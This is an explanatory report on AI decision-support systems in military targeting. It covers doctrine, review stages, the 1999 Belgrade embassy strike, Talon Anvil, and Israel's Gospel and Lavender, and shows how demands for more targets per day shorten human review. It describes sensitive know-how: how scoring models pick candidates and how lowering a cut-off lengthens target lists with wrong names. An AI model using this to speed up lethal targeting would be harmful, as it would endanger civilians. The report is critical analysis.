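# How demands for more targets and faster strikes shorten human review in AI-assisted targeting

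## How a target is proposed, checked and approved

Targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, rank the choices and match a weapon or other means to each one. A target may be a building, a vehicle, a person, an organisation or something intangible, such as a data network. Several armed forces now give their targeting analysts AI decision-support systems, which gather data and propose or rank options, such as targets, for a person to decide on. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human input at the time. With decision support, a person must still decide before a strike, but that person is under time pressure because the software can propose targets faster than people can study them and commanders want more strikes per day.

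The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for all the American services acting together, publicly describes in some detail the steps between proposing a target and striking it. The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it, so outsiders can study only the 2018 sequence of checks. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays Bloomberg's account of the internal documents. According to that account, the older rules have a human operator start every action, while the revision foresees AI starting some steps under human supervision.

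### One target, from detection to assessment

Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse holds missiles. They work from guidance that the joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, has already issued on which kinds of target matter most, what counts as an identification, and who may approve what. They break the enemy's missile force into parts, such as launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores and command links, and ask how much each part contributes. They start to consider the warehouse when a satellite image, an intercepted call or an informant's report points to it.

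The next step is target development. An analyst opens an electronic folder on the warehouse and fills it in stages, from a first identification to the detail an attack needs, including measured coordinates for the points a weapon should hit. Once the folder meets an intermediate standard and passes the command's quality control, the warehouse goes onto a list of candidates. A candidate is a person, object or place that an analyst or a machine has proposed as a target but nobody has yet approved.

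The folder may then go to intelligence agencies for vetting, where they comment on whether the warehouse has the function the analyst ascribes to it and whether civilians also use it. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases. Expert attention was scarce enough in 2018 that the doctrine rationed it. After vetting, a board or similar body decides whether the warehouse fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how troops may use force. The doctrine uses the word "validation" only for this last decision. In the broader sense that matters for human review, validation means checking that a candidate is what it is said to be, is still so, and may lawfully be attacked. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence"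 in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew public attention to a Pentagon manual that contains a warning, in bold type, that careless target development can in extreme cases do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

Staff also check the warehouse against the no-strike list, a register of sites and other entities protected by international law or the rules of engagement, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and neutral embassies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) governs the list. In a formal reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany pointed out that a site may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed site does not always violate the law. A practical weakness is that the list covers only what someone has entered, so the American doctrine calls for continuous updates.

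Specialists then choose a weapon that would do the intended damage, and trained and certified staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilians and civilian objects the strike would harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) list the tools for this estimate in a syllabus for the qualifying course, including a casualty worksheet and reference tables showing how far from the impact each weapon endangers its surroundings. If the expected harm exceeds a threshold set for the region, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The doctrine rules out deciding by numbers alone, even when the expected harm is below the threshold.

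A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. In planned strikes, lawyers review the compiled intelligence throughout the process, CBS News reports, so their opinion can be only as good as that intelligence. Planners then add the warehouse to a draft list of targets ranked by priority. The commander approves, rejects or amends the list, normally after a briefing that summarises the plan, so one decision can cover many targets.

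The unit that receives the order plans its mission in detail. Before the attack, its members and the operations staff confirm that the warehouse is at the location given in the folder, that striking it still serves the purpose of the operation, and that no friendly forces are in the way. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, the weapon's performance and the collateral harm, and recommend a second strike if the first failed.

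### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The warehouse is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff have enough time to put the target into a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff identify too late for the plan, or that they had not expected to be able to attack in the current period. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against the common mistake of equating deliberate with fixed targets and dynamic with mobile ones. The difference is time, so a bridge can become a dynamic target if enemy troops reach it sooner than planners expected. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) replaced "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and "dynamic" to match allies' terms.

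The standard example of deliberate targeting is the air tasking cycle, which ends with one order for all air missions in a 24-hour period. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out the cycle's timetable, in which some stages overlap.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day begins | Main product |
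|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Directive with the commander's aims |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Prioritised target list |
| Choice of weapons, allocation of aircraft | 48 to 18 | Master attack plan |
| Writing and sending of orders | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order |
| Execution | 0, lasting 24 hours | Missions flown |
| Assessment | During and after | Damage reports for the next list |

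A new order takes effect every day, so a staff on this timetable is preparing about three at once. Each cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. Most of the 72 hours goes on coordination, because every target needs a suitable weapon, an aircraft that can carry it past the air defences, a crew, tankers for refuelling, radio frequencies and often an escort. The delay repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to one of the two authors, who was there. Franks had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent.

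Dynamic targeting compresses the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, a drone crew finds what looks like a missile launcher on a road. Analysts use other sensors to fix its position and confirm what it is, then track it. In the fourth step, staff validate the target, check it against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage, select a weapon and obtain approval. Forces then engage the target and make a first assessment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general rigour as in deliberate targeting but accept that staff may know less detail about the target before the attack. They expect approval to take much less time when one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon. Only the joint force commander may designate a target as time-sensitive, the most urgent class, and in doing so accepts a higher risk.

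Shorter reviews were already part of targeting before AI arrived, but they were limited to a small number of cases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that an air force holds back only a few aircraft for dynamic targets, and that a few dozen changes at short notice are enough to overwhelm the system.

### Where the software enters

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a military decision-support system by six functions. It takes in data of many kinds, generates findings for particular users, lets them build their own displays, automates the steps that carry out a decision, shares its data with other users and connects directly to existing military systems. The first two functions are used in the early stages of targeting, where the software takes over searching, sorting and cross-referencing. Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that only process intelligence, for instance by transcribing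 and translating intercepted speech, from systems that nominate targets. Israel's Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) points to buildings and other objects, and its Lavender system ranks people, according to press accounts that the army disputes. Both kinds of system may be equally likely to make the same mistake, but a mistaken nomination is fewer steps away from killing someone.

Software also takes over work in later stages. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives software tasks in each step of the Army's four-step method (decide, detect, deliver, assess): ranking the means of attack, recognising targets in sensor data, pairing weapons with targets, and interpreting images of the damage. Crifasi would leave the rules of engagement, military necessity and proportionality (the weighing of civilian harm against military gain) to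 humans, and says time is the most compelling measure of what AI adds. The American Maven Smart System already sends target data and firing orders to artillery units once a human has approved them. The Georgetown study's comparable system for the air tasking cycle is still a proposal.

Speed is the selling point of AI-assisted targeting. In a March 2026 post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, wrote that AI can cut some work from hours or even days to seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. That assurance may or may not answer the worry about hasty review, depending on which human decision it refers to.

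### Two human reviews

An analyst reviews a candidate target, and a commander approves a strike. In public debate, people often treat these two steps as one and call it "a human in the loop", although the steps involve different people, questions and evidence.

The Israeli army's rules separate identifying a target from deciding to strike it, according to a statement last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024). A trained analyst must independently examine the basis of any suggestion from Habsora, using the underlying sources, before identifying an object as a military target. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the identification. An operational commander who was not among the officers who identified the target later decides whether to strike, after considering operational, legal and humanitarian advice and an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that specific strike. The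 army says press reports that its systems select targets autonomously are false. The statement is evidence of what the rules require, but it does not include the facts in dispute, which are how long analysts spend on each candidate and how often they reject a suggestion.

The analyst judges whether the warehouse holds missiles, and the commander decides whether to destroy it now, with this weapon, given the expected harm to civilians. The commander's briefing relies on the analyst's judgment, so a commander who spends an hour on the decision can still be wrong about what the warehouse holds. Officials who promise that a human makes the final decision are describing the commander's approval, and their promise can be true even if the analyst's review shrinks to very little. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control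 over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### What "targets per day" can mean

Throughput is the number of targets that pass a given stage per hour or day, so a figure means little unless the reader knows the stage. Software and analysts propose targets, boards and commanders usually approve only some of them, and forces usually strike only some of those. American doctrine provides for a cut line on the priority list because a command may nominate more targets than it can attack.

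Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the American campaign against Iran hit 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. These counts measure operational tempo, the pace at which a force plans and carries out its actions, but not how many candidate targets people reviewed on those days. Commands keep target banks, which are stored lists of targets that staff have already developed and approved in principle. A force could therefore strike 1,000 targets in a day after developing them at a rate of one a day for 1,000 days. If it had instead found all 1,000 on the morning of the attack, its analysts would have had far less time to review each one.

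Information in a target bank can go out of date, for example if missiles are moved out of a warehouse and a clinic moves in. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns before a strike, especially when much time has passed since validation. Striking many targets from a bank therefore puts pressure on this later review, whereas adding many new candidates puts pressure on the initial validation.

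### Automation bias and review time

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, an analyst might see a high score beside a name and pass over a recent report that the person has left the armed group. An analyst who agrees with the machine after checking the sources is not showing this bias, so a high rate of agreement does not prove bias by itself, because the advice may be good. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system presents a recommendation can incline people to accept it, even when the whole decision is formally theirs.

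Review time is the working time a person spends examining one candidate target before accepting or rejecting it. It excludes the hours a folder waits in a queue or a plan waits for aircraft. A decision-support system may shorten those waits without changing review time, and may even lengthen review time by freeing analysts from searching for documents. But the same system can also deliver more candidates to the same analysts when their commanders want more targets to strike, which could leave less time to review each one. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that when humans and machines work at different paces, the technology may come to drive human decisions.

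## Why commanders ask for more targets per day

Commanders wanted more targets, and faster, long before they had AI to supply them. Their reasons concern both delay, the time between detecting a target and hitting it, and throughput, which here means the number of targets struck per day. The two are easy to confuse, but a force can cut the delay on every target without striking more of them or shortening anyone's review. A demand for more targets per day affects review more directly.

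### The military case

Delay matters most when the target moves. Suppose a launcher fires a missile and drives away ten minutes later. If the return strike takes thirty minutes, it hits an empty road or whoever has arrived since. A quick strike on good information can therefore be safer for bystanders than a slow one. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College expect the problem to grow in a war against a well-equipped army. They point out that staff prepare deliberate targets 24 to 96 hours ahead, and many of the enemy's vehicles will probably have moved before the strike. More targets would then move from the plan to dynamic targeting, where the same teams must deal with them at short notice.

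Commanders ask for more targets per day partly because the enemy is looking for targets too. A rocket battery that survives the morning can fire on troops in the afternoon, so a commander who waits for a better photograph accepts a risk to those troops. An analyst or a program can mistake a harmless lorry for a launcher, but can also overlook a real launcher. Either mistake may kill people, so anyone who defends long reviews has to account for both.

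Scale is another reason commanders ask for more targets per day. For two decades American forces mostly hunted individuals and small groups who hid among civilians. These targets appeared rarely, and analysts could spend weeks or months on one. In what the US Army calls large-scale combat operations, meaning war between major armed forces, Lowrance and colleagues expect thousands of targets a day, many of them weapons that endanger troops until they are destroyed. Satellites could scan the area around an enemy base, and software could turn the images into thousands of detections within seconds. If an analyst must look at each one, a queue forms and adds to the delay.

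As a remedy, they propose varying the amount of human checking with a controller based on fuzzy logic, a technique that applies rules to graded judgments such as "moderately confident". The controller weighs the software's confidence in a detection, its confidence in the choice of weapon, the likely harm to civilians and friendly troops, and the risk the commander will accept on that mission. A detection skips the analyst's inspection and moves to the next stage when confidence is high and the commander accepts more risk. If confidence is low, the process stops until a person has checked the detection. An officer still approves every strike. To prevent a new queue at that step, the proposal would let many officers approve strikes and let busy staffs pass targets to others.

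This is the most careful version of the military case, and it explicitly allows a commander to cut review time to protect the force. Its weakness is that the approving officer would sometimes receive an identification that no person had examined and have little time to examine it. The software can also assign high confidence to a wrong identification. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on summer pictures of vehicles in the open is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden vehicles in winter.

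The broadest argument for speed is that a faster campaign ends sooner and kills fewer people. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom the Israeli army briefed on its AI in 2021, made this argument to The Washington Post about Israel's efforts to find and remove enemy capabilities. Hamre (1999), then US deputy secretary of defence, had already used it in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* to explain why American planners had wanted to destroy a Yugoslav arms-procurement office.

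Whether more strikes per day save civilian lives by shortening a war depends on how much they shorten it and how many civilians each strike kills. If a war lasts T days, with s strikes a day that each kill h civilians on average, and everything else in the war, such as enemy attacks, ground fighting and hunger, kills o civilians a day, then total civilian deaths are T × (s × h + o). In an invented example, a war lasts 60 days, with 100 strikes a day, one civilian death per ten strikes, and 20 other civilian deaths a day. The total is 60 × (10 + 20), or 1,800. If doubling the daily strikes halves the length of the war, the total falls to 30 × (20 + 20), or 1,200. The war still involves the same number of strikes, so the whole reduction comes from having fewer days of deaths from other causes. But if hurried review also doubles the deaths per strike, the total is 30 × (40 + 20), or 1,800 again.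 And if the enemy does not give in any sooner, doubling the daily strikes raises the total to 2,400, even if deaths per strike stay the same.

The argument that faster strikes shorten wars depends on an enemy who yields to a faster pace, and recent wars offer it limited support. The Israeli army reported dropping 1,000 bombs a day in the first week of its campaign in Gaza, according to Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* (2025), and the war went on for two years. A fast start therefore does not guarantee a short war, but this case does not refute the argument, since nobody knows how long a slower campaign would have lasted.

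None of these arguments implies a particular number of targets per day. When numbers do appear, it matters how binding they are. A formal quota is an order to deliver a set number of targets in a set time, while an aspiration is a number that leaders hope to reach or think possible. Superiors can also apply informal pressure without a number, by shouting, asking why the target list is so short, or praising teams with long ones.

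### Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its government's violence against the Albanian population of Kosovo. The alliance's commander, the American general Wesley Clark, started with a short list of targets. *Wesley Clark’s War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that planners had briefed him on at least 120 targets over the preceding months and that he submitted 51 of them. Each proposal then took about two weeks to pass through American and NATO channels.

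The list was long enough for the short war NATO's leaders hoped for, in which the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, would give way after a few nights. He held out, and NATO ran short of targets. By the end of the first month, as many as 80 per cent of strikes were against fixed sites that NATO had already hit. Some of those sites were large or under repair, but aircrews complained that they were "bouncing rubble" and risking their lives to break up bricks. Clark still wanted the bombing to continue, and pressed planners to find 2,000 targets. NATO's master file grew from 169 targets on the eve of the war to more than 976 by early June, still less than half of what Clark wanted. Those were only candidates, and governments were slow to approve them until the end of the war.

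The search for targets spread to parts of the government that did not normally propose any. Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, told Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* that sometime in March the military command let the agency know it was looking for more targets. The CIA usually commented on targets that others had proposed. This time its Counter-Proliferation Division, which had no special knowledge of Yugoslavia or of targeting, put together a complete proposal to strike the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought arms for the Yugoslav forces.

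The officer who prepared the target had a street address in Belgrade and needed coordinates. None of the three maps available showed the building, so the officer estimated its position with a method soldiers use to locate distant points on land, which gives only approximate results. The building the officer picked, about 300 metres from the right one, was the Chinese embassy. On 7 May an American bomber hit it precisely, killing at least three people and causing a diplomatic crisis with China.

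Several checks failed to catch the first mistake before the bombing. Nobody at the three CIA meetings that were held to review the proposal asked how the officer had found the location. Reviewers at the US military's European headquarters and on the Joint Staff in Washington assumed the location was right because the file contained no warning that it might be wrong. They checked the coordinates against a database into which an analyst had entered those same coordinates, so the two were certain to match. The no-strike databases still listed the embassy at an address about four miles away, which it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new building, but nobody consulted them. Three days before the attack, an intelligence officer who had come across the proposal by chance phoned the targeting staff in Naples to question the location. This officer called again on the evening of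 the attack, when the aircraft was already on its way.

It is unclear how far the demand for targets caused this. Tenet refused to use time pressure as an excuse, saying that intelligence has to be at its best when the pressure is greatest. At the same hearing, Representative Heather Wilson asked whether there had been pressure or repeated requests to nominate more targets, and Hamre said yes, because the campaign had gone on longer than expected. Representative Julian Dixon pointed out that a pilot under fire has a split second, whereas the officials who located this target had weeks, which weakens the case for blaming haste. The officer worked out the location in mid-April, and the attack came in May.

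The demand for targets probably did its damage by bringing in a nominating office that lacked the skills and written procedures for the job, and by giving everyone downstream a file that looked complete when the command was short of files. Tenet described a chain of reviewers who each assumed that someone else had checked. Review can become shallow in this way even when there is time to do it more thoroughly.

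The campaign's overall record also limits what one case can prove. Hamre counted more than 900 targets attacked and 30 instances of unintended damage. In ten of those, the weapons hit the intended target but also killed civilians. In three more, people picked out the wrong target, and in two, equipment failed. Fourteen were still unexplained in July 1999. The embassy was the only known case in which staff had misidentified a target while developing it, so if the longer list produced many weak nominations, few of them led to a documented disaster of that kind. Clark's goal of 2,000 candidate targets is still the closest thing to a quota in the public history of targeting pressure. Planners worked towards it, but it was a total rather than a daily rate.

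Hamre proposed a modest correction in which each target folder would state how its author located the target and how confident the author was. Standards would be stricter for offices in cities than for oil refineries, which are hard to misidentify. He added that the Pentagon had to balance such checks against the need for efficient operations in wartime.

### Talon Anvil

Units can also face pressure to strike quickly without a numerical quota. In December 2021 the New York Times described Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that directed attacks on the Islamic State group in Syria from 2014 to 2019. The cell at times had fewer than 20 people and worked around the clock in three shifts. Current and former officials told the newspaper that it classed many strikes as self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting, because the self-defence rules let it act quickly and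 with little outside scrutiny. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who had studied the military's data on civilian harm, said that the rate of civilian casualties had risen steadily over several years.

Talon Anvil had no known target quota. The officials instead described a team that could reach the same strike by a fast or a slow route and, under pressure to act, kept choosing the fast one. In Kosovo the approval process had been slow enough to frustrate the commander, but in Syria the cell could largely approve its own strikes, and its haste harmed people who had no part in the decision.

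### Israel's empty target bank

Israel's air force faced Clark's problem in the Gaza wars of 2014 and 2021, when it struck roughly 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out. "They were hitting everything they had," Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, told Arab News.

A force that starts with B targets in its bank, strikes s a day and adds n new ones a day will run out after B ÷ (s − n) days. With 3,000 targets, 200 strikes a day and 50 additions a day, the bank is empty after 20 days. A commander who wants to fight longer can fill the bank before the war, strike more slowly, or develop targets faster. Two less attractive choices are to hit the same places again, as NATO did, and to lower the standard for what counts as a target.

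Filling the target bank by hand was slow. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each target before it entered the bank, people familiar with the work told The Washington Post. In 2019 the army set up a targets division in its intelligence directorate to produce more targets. That year an intelligence officer, Yossi Sariel, began a sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington, during which he wrote a book under a pen name, *The Human-Machine Team*, on how AI could remove the constraint. Sariel asked readers to imagine 80,000 targets ready before a war and 1,500 new ones every day during it. He argued that people were the "bottleneck" in both creating and approving targets, and that teams of machines and investigators could clear it.

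By the formula above, a bank of that size would never run out at the pace of 2014 or 2021. Even at 2,000 strikes a day, it would last 160 days. Sariel's figures are a personal aspiration, and no order is known to have adopted them. They carry more weight than most authors' hopes because Sariel took command of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, in February 2021 and championed the development of Habsora. Sariel also includes "approval" in the bottleneck, which makes human review one of the delays to remove, whereas speeding up only the search for targets would leave the reviewer's task intact.

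After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army's target bank ran low again. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the army used Habsora to refill it quickly so the bombing could continue without a break. On 2 November the army announced that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. That is about 460 a day since the war began, two to four times the pace of the earlier wars. The army released the figure with a video of exploding buildings set to dramatic music, and presented the operation as a "target factory".

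One intelligence officer complained that the work was like a factory, with no time to look deeply into a target, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. *Everything is intentional*, by the campaign group BDS Movement, quotes the remark from a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. In a second investigation in 2024, an officer told the same outlets that superiors constantly demanded more targets and shouted at the staff to get them.

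This is evidence of informal pressure. Nobody has published an Israeli order that sets a daily number of targets, and the testimony comes from a small group. According to Common Dreams, the first investigation drew on seven current and former intelligence officials, all anonymous. They may have been unhappier than their colleagues, but their account fits the army's own publicity, which also measured success by the number of targets. The army denies that its use of AI endangers lives, and told the Post that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether superiors rewarded quantity.

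The demand did not come from the software either. Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, told Arab News that the civilian death toll could also reflect policy changes after 7 October that were unrelated to technology. Sylvia made the related point that AI lets an armed force apply its existing procedures faster and on a larger scale. If those procedures already reward long target lists, faster tools will make the lists longer.

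### American goals

American forces have published some of the most ambitious numbers, which measure different things. Many come from the XVIII Airborne Corps, a large Army formation that must be ready to deploy anywhere at short notice. According to CSET, a team of 20 people using the Maven Smart System in a demonstration did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that the corps also set itself a goal of making 1,000 good decisions in an hour on the battlefield, choosing some targets and dismissing others. That goal applies to the review stage at a peak moment and includes rejected targets, so it doesn't establish how many strikes would follow.

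*Defense Command and Control* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, contains a second pair of figures. During one operation the corps's targeting team processed 55 targets a day, and officials told the auditors that they believed advanced AI tools could raise the number to 5,000, about ninety times as many. The higher figure is a belief about the future, with no date or order behind it. "Processed" is also vague, since it might mean that the team passed all 55 targets or that it looked at 55 and dropped some.

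US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told the same auditors that better data sharing and processing now let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours as before. It made this claim about its capacity before using that capacity in the 2026 campaign in Iran. According to GAO, the effort grew out of a concern that most units lacked the data to find large numbers of targets and act on them quickly. Analysts were reading from one screen and retyping into another, a practice known as the "swivel chair". Ending it would free hours for review, unless commanders add enough targets to fill those hours.

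The Pentagon's leadership has since made speed a policy. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. He also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum gives the Pentagon's AI office authority to make data available across the services. CSET observes that high-level support for removing bureaucratic barriers has never been stronger.

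Hegseth's deadline is for adopting software and sets no quota for strikes, so its effect on targeting is indirect. A commander who already wants more targets now has a superior who has written that delay is the greater risk. An officer who asks for a slower rollout, or for more testing of how analysts use a new tool, has to argue against that judgment. It is defensible for a force that expects to fight an equal, but harder to defend in a campaign against a much weaker enemy, where waiting another hour seldom endangers the attacker's own troops.

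### How a count becomes the goal

Commanders want the enemy to lose launchers, fuel and command posts. They use the number of targets as a proxy for those losses because it is easy to count and available to supervisors every evening. Confirming that a target was what its file described may take weeks or never happen, since the attacker often cannot inspect the ruins. The result is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. When managers steer by a measure, people work to raise the number, and it stops tracking what it stood for.

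Suppose a team examines ten candidate targets in a shift and finds good evidence for six. It can approve those six if the commander wants only well-supported targets. But if the commander wants nine, the team must either find better evidence for three more, which it lacks the time to do, or approve three on weak evidence. It can do the latter without being ordered to. Approving weak candidates raises that shift's count, while the harm they may do is distant and hard to trace to any one analyst.

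Rejecting a candidate takes as much work as accepting one and adds nothing to the total, so an analyst judged by targets produced has a reason to spend little time on doubts. The background work that makes doubts possible also adds nothing to the total. In 1999 Tenet told Congress that intelligence staff saw database upkeep as unrewarding and little noticed, and that it was often the first work to be dropped when resources were tight. The agencies had moved people off it to support current operations. Their databases existed to list targets, and the places that bombers must avoid received little attention, so the no-strike system did not register an embassy's move across Belgrade.

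Auditors can unintentionally reinforce the focus on volume. GAO criticised the Pentagon for spending on data-sharing without measurable goals and recommended a way to track progress, which is sensible advice for a programme with a budget request of $1.4 billion in one year. But the successes officials cited included a tenfold rise in targets and a 600 per cent gain in software efficiency. Targeting staff can measure volume before anything else. The share of targets that later proved wrong would be a better guide to quality, but it is much harder to obtain.

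The XVIII Airborne Corps's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour does less damage than a count of accepted targets would, because it counts dismissing a target the same as choosing one. Analysts lose nothing by rejecting a target, which removes the bias towards acceptance, but they are still under pressure to decide quickly.

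## How software multiplies the number of candidates

Analysts searching by hand cannot find hundreds of targets a day, even under pressure from their superiors. Software can come much closer because it searches the data armed forces already hold far faster than people can read it. The best-known examples are Israel's Gospel (for buildings and other objects) and Lavender (for people), and the American Maven Smart System. Neither country has published a full technical description of its systems, so most of the detail comes from officials, former staff and company documents.

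### From stored intelligence to a building

Gospel searches a database that the Israeli army calls "the pool". The Washington Post reports that Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, developed it after communication failures in the 2006 war in Lebanon. The army feeds its software more data than any staff could read, including intercepted calls and messages, satellite images, phone numbers, social media profiles, lists of known contacts, and signals from drones, aircraft and underground sensors.

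Hundreds of algorithms search this material for different signs. Engineers trained one to scan thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. Image recognition can also compare pictures of the same field over several years and pick out tiny changes that might mean a new tunnel. Gospel collects the results. An analyst queries it, receives the coordinates of possible targets, and vets each one. A former military leader who worked on the systems told the Post that they cut a week's work to 30 minutes. That is 80 times as fast for a 40-hour week, but the estimate seems to cover the search and not the vetting.

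Many of the signs have innocent explanations. Soil may be disturbed because someone hid a launcher there or because a farmer dug a drain. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and the army's language software could not tell those conversations from conversations about fruit. One person familiar with the problem asked the Post whether anyone wanted to hear about every watermelon in Gaza. The more conversations the software covers, the more of these false leads someone has to sort out.

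Human Rights Watch, citing press reports, says that Gospel identifies targets including military sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army reportedly attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. Because family homes are included, each new suspect can also add a building as a candidate target. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army also has a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place. According to press reports, that place is often the family home.

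The IDF describes Gospel more modestly. In the October 2026 version of its statement, it says that Gospel and Lavender only direct analysts' attention to information that is likely to matter. It says the systems produce no intelligence that an analyst could not have reached without them, and that they cannot be the sole basis for a target. Even on this account, the software raises the number of candidates, because an analyst who would have needed a week of studying photographs to find a buried launcher can now find it in a morning and move on to the next one.

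People later in the process could not always tell which candidates came from software. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the daily reports for senior commanders did not state whether information came from an algorithm or a human source, so commanders had no way to pick out the machine's suggestions for closer questioning. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post, adding that even the person preparing the report may not have known the difference.

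### From known members to a score

Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender, which dates from 2020, scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch bases its account of how Lavender probably works on a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI and data science described a tool for "finding new terrorists". The organization believes the tool was either Lavender or another system with the same underlying technology.

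The method is called positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both kinds, such as pictures labelled "tank" or "not a tank". Here the army has a list of people it regards as members, and everyone else is unlabelled. Most of the unlabelled people are civilians, but some are unidentified members. The software looks for features that are more common among people on the list than among everyone else, and gives a high score to anyone who has many of them. According to the Post's sources, features that could raise a score included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing phone numbers and addresses, and being named in Hamas files.

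Suppose, for illustration, that the army has identified one in five members of an armed group, and that these known members are typical of the rest. If 4 per cent of people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts are known members, then about 20 per cent of people with that pattern are members, known or unknown. This estimate fails if the known members are unusual. If most of them are commanders, for example, the software learns what commanders have in common, and its scores are less reliable for everyone else. The method doesn't require a list of confirmed civilians, but without one its mistakes are harder to measure.

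War can also change what a feature indicates. Human Rights Watch notes that people in conflict zones may switch numbers or devices in an emergency. When much of a population has fled its homes, a recent change of phone and address no longer distinguishes militants from their neighbours. A model trained before the war would keep raising the scores of people who had moved until someone retrained it.

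The army calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. It denies that the database is a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack, and does not mention scores in its statement. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a database can store a score beside each name. Human Rights Watch could not document how far the army combined these tools with other intelligence.

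### The cut-off score

Noah Sylvia explains in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that models that score potential targets give a likelihood instead of a yes or no. Their users therefore need a cut-off score, above which the system puts a person or object forward as a candidate. Israeli officers reportedly set the cut-off for Lavender. Users choose the level according to how many names they want and how many wrong names they will accept, neither of which the model can determine.

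In an invented example, software screens 500,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 470,000 are not. The model produces two very different lists from the same scores.

| | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 15,000 | 25,500 |
| Other people on the list | 940 | 9,400 |
| Length of the list | 15,940 | 34,900 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 6 per cent | 27 per cent |
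| Fighters missed | 15,000 | 4,500 |

The looser cut-off wrongly marks 2 per cent of the people who are not fighters, which is a large group because those people outnumber the fighters by almost 16 to 1. It roughly doubles the length of the list and raises the number of wrong names tenfold.

The extra names are also wrong much more often than the list as a whole. Lowering the cut-off adds 18,960 people, of whom 8,460, or 45 per cent, are not fighters. An analyst who has learned from the strict list that the machine is nearly always right would find almost half of the new names wrong.

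A commander who demands more names can thus get them by having the cut-off lowered, with no change to the model, the data or the staff. The engineers can still truthfully report that their model performs as well as before. Sylvia infers that the Israeli army has some threshold for strikes. He warns that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, and argues that a high one would reduce the risk of killing civilians by mistake if the model is reliable.

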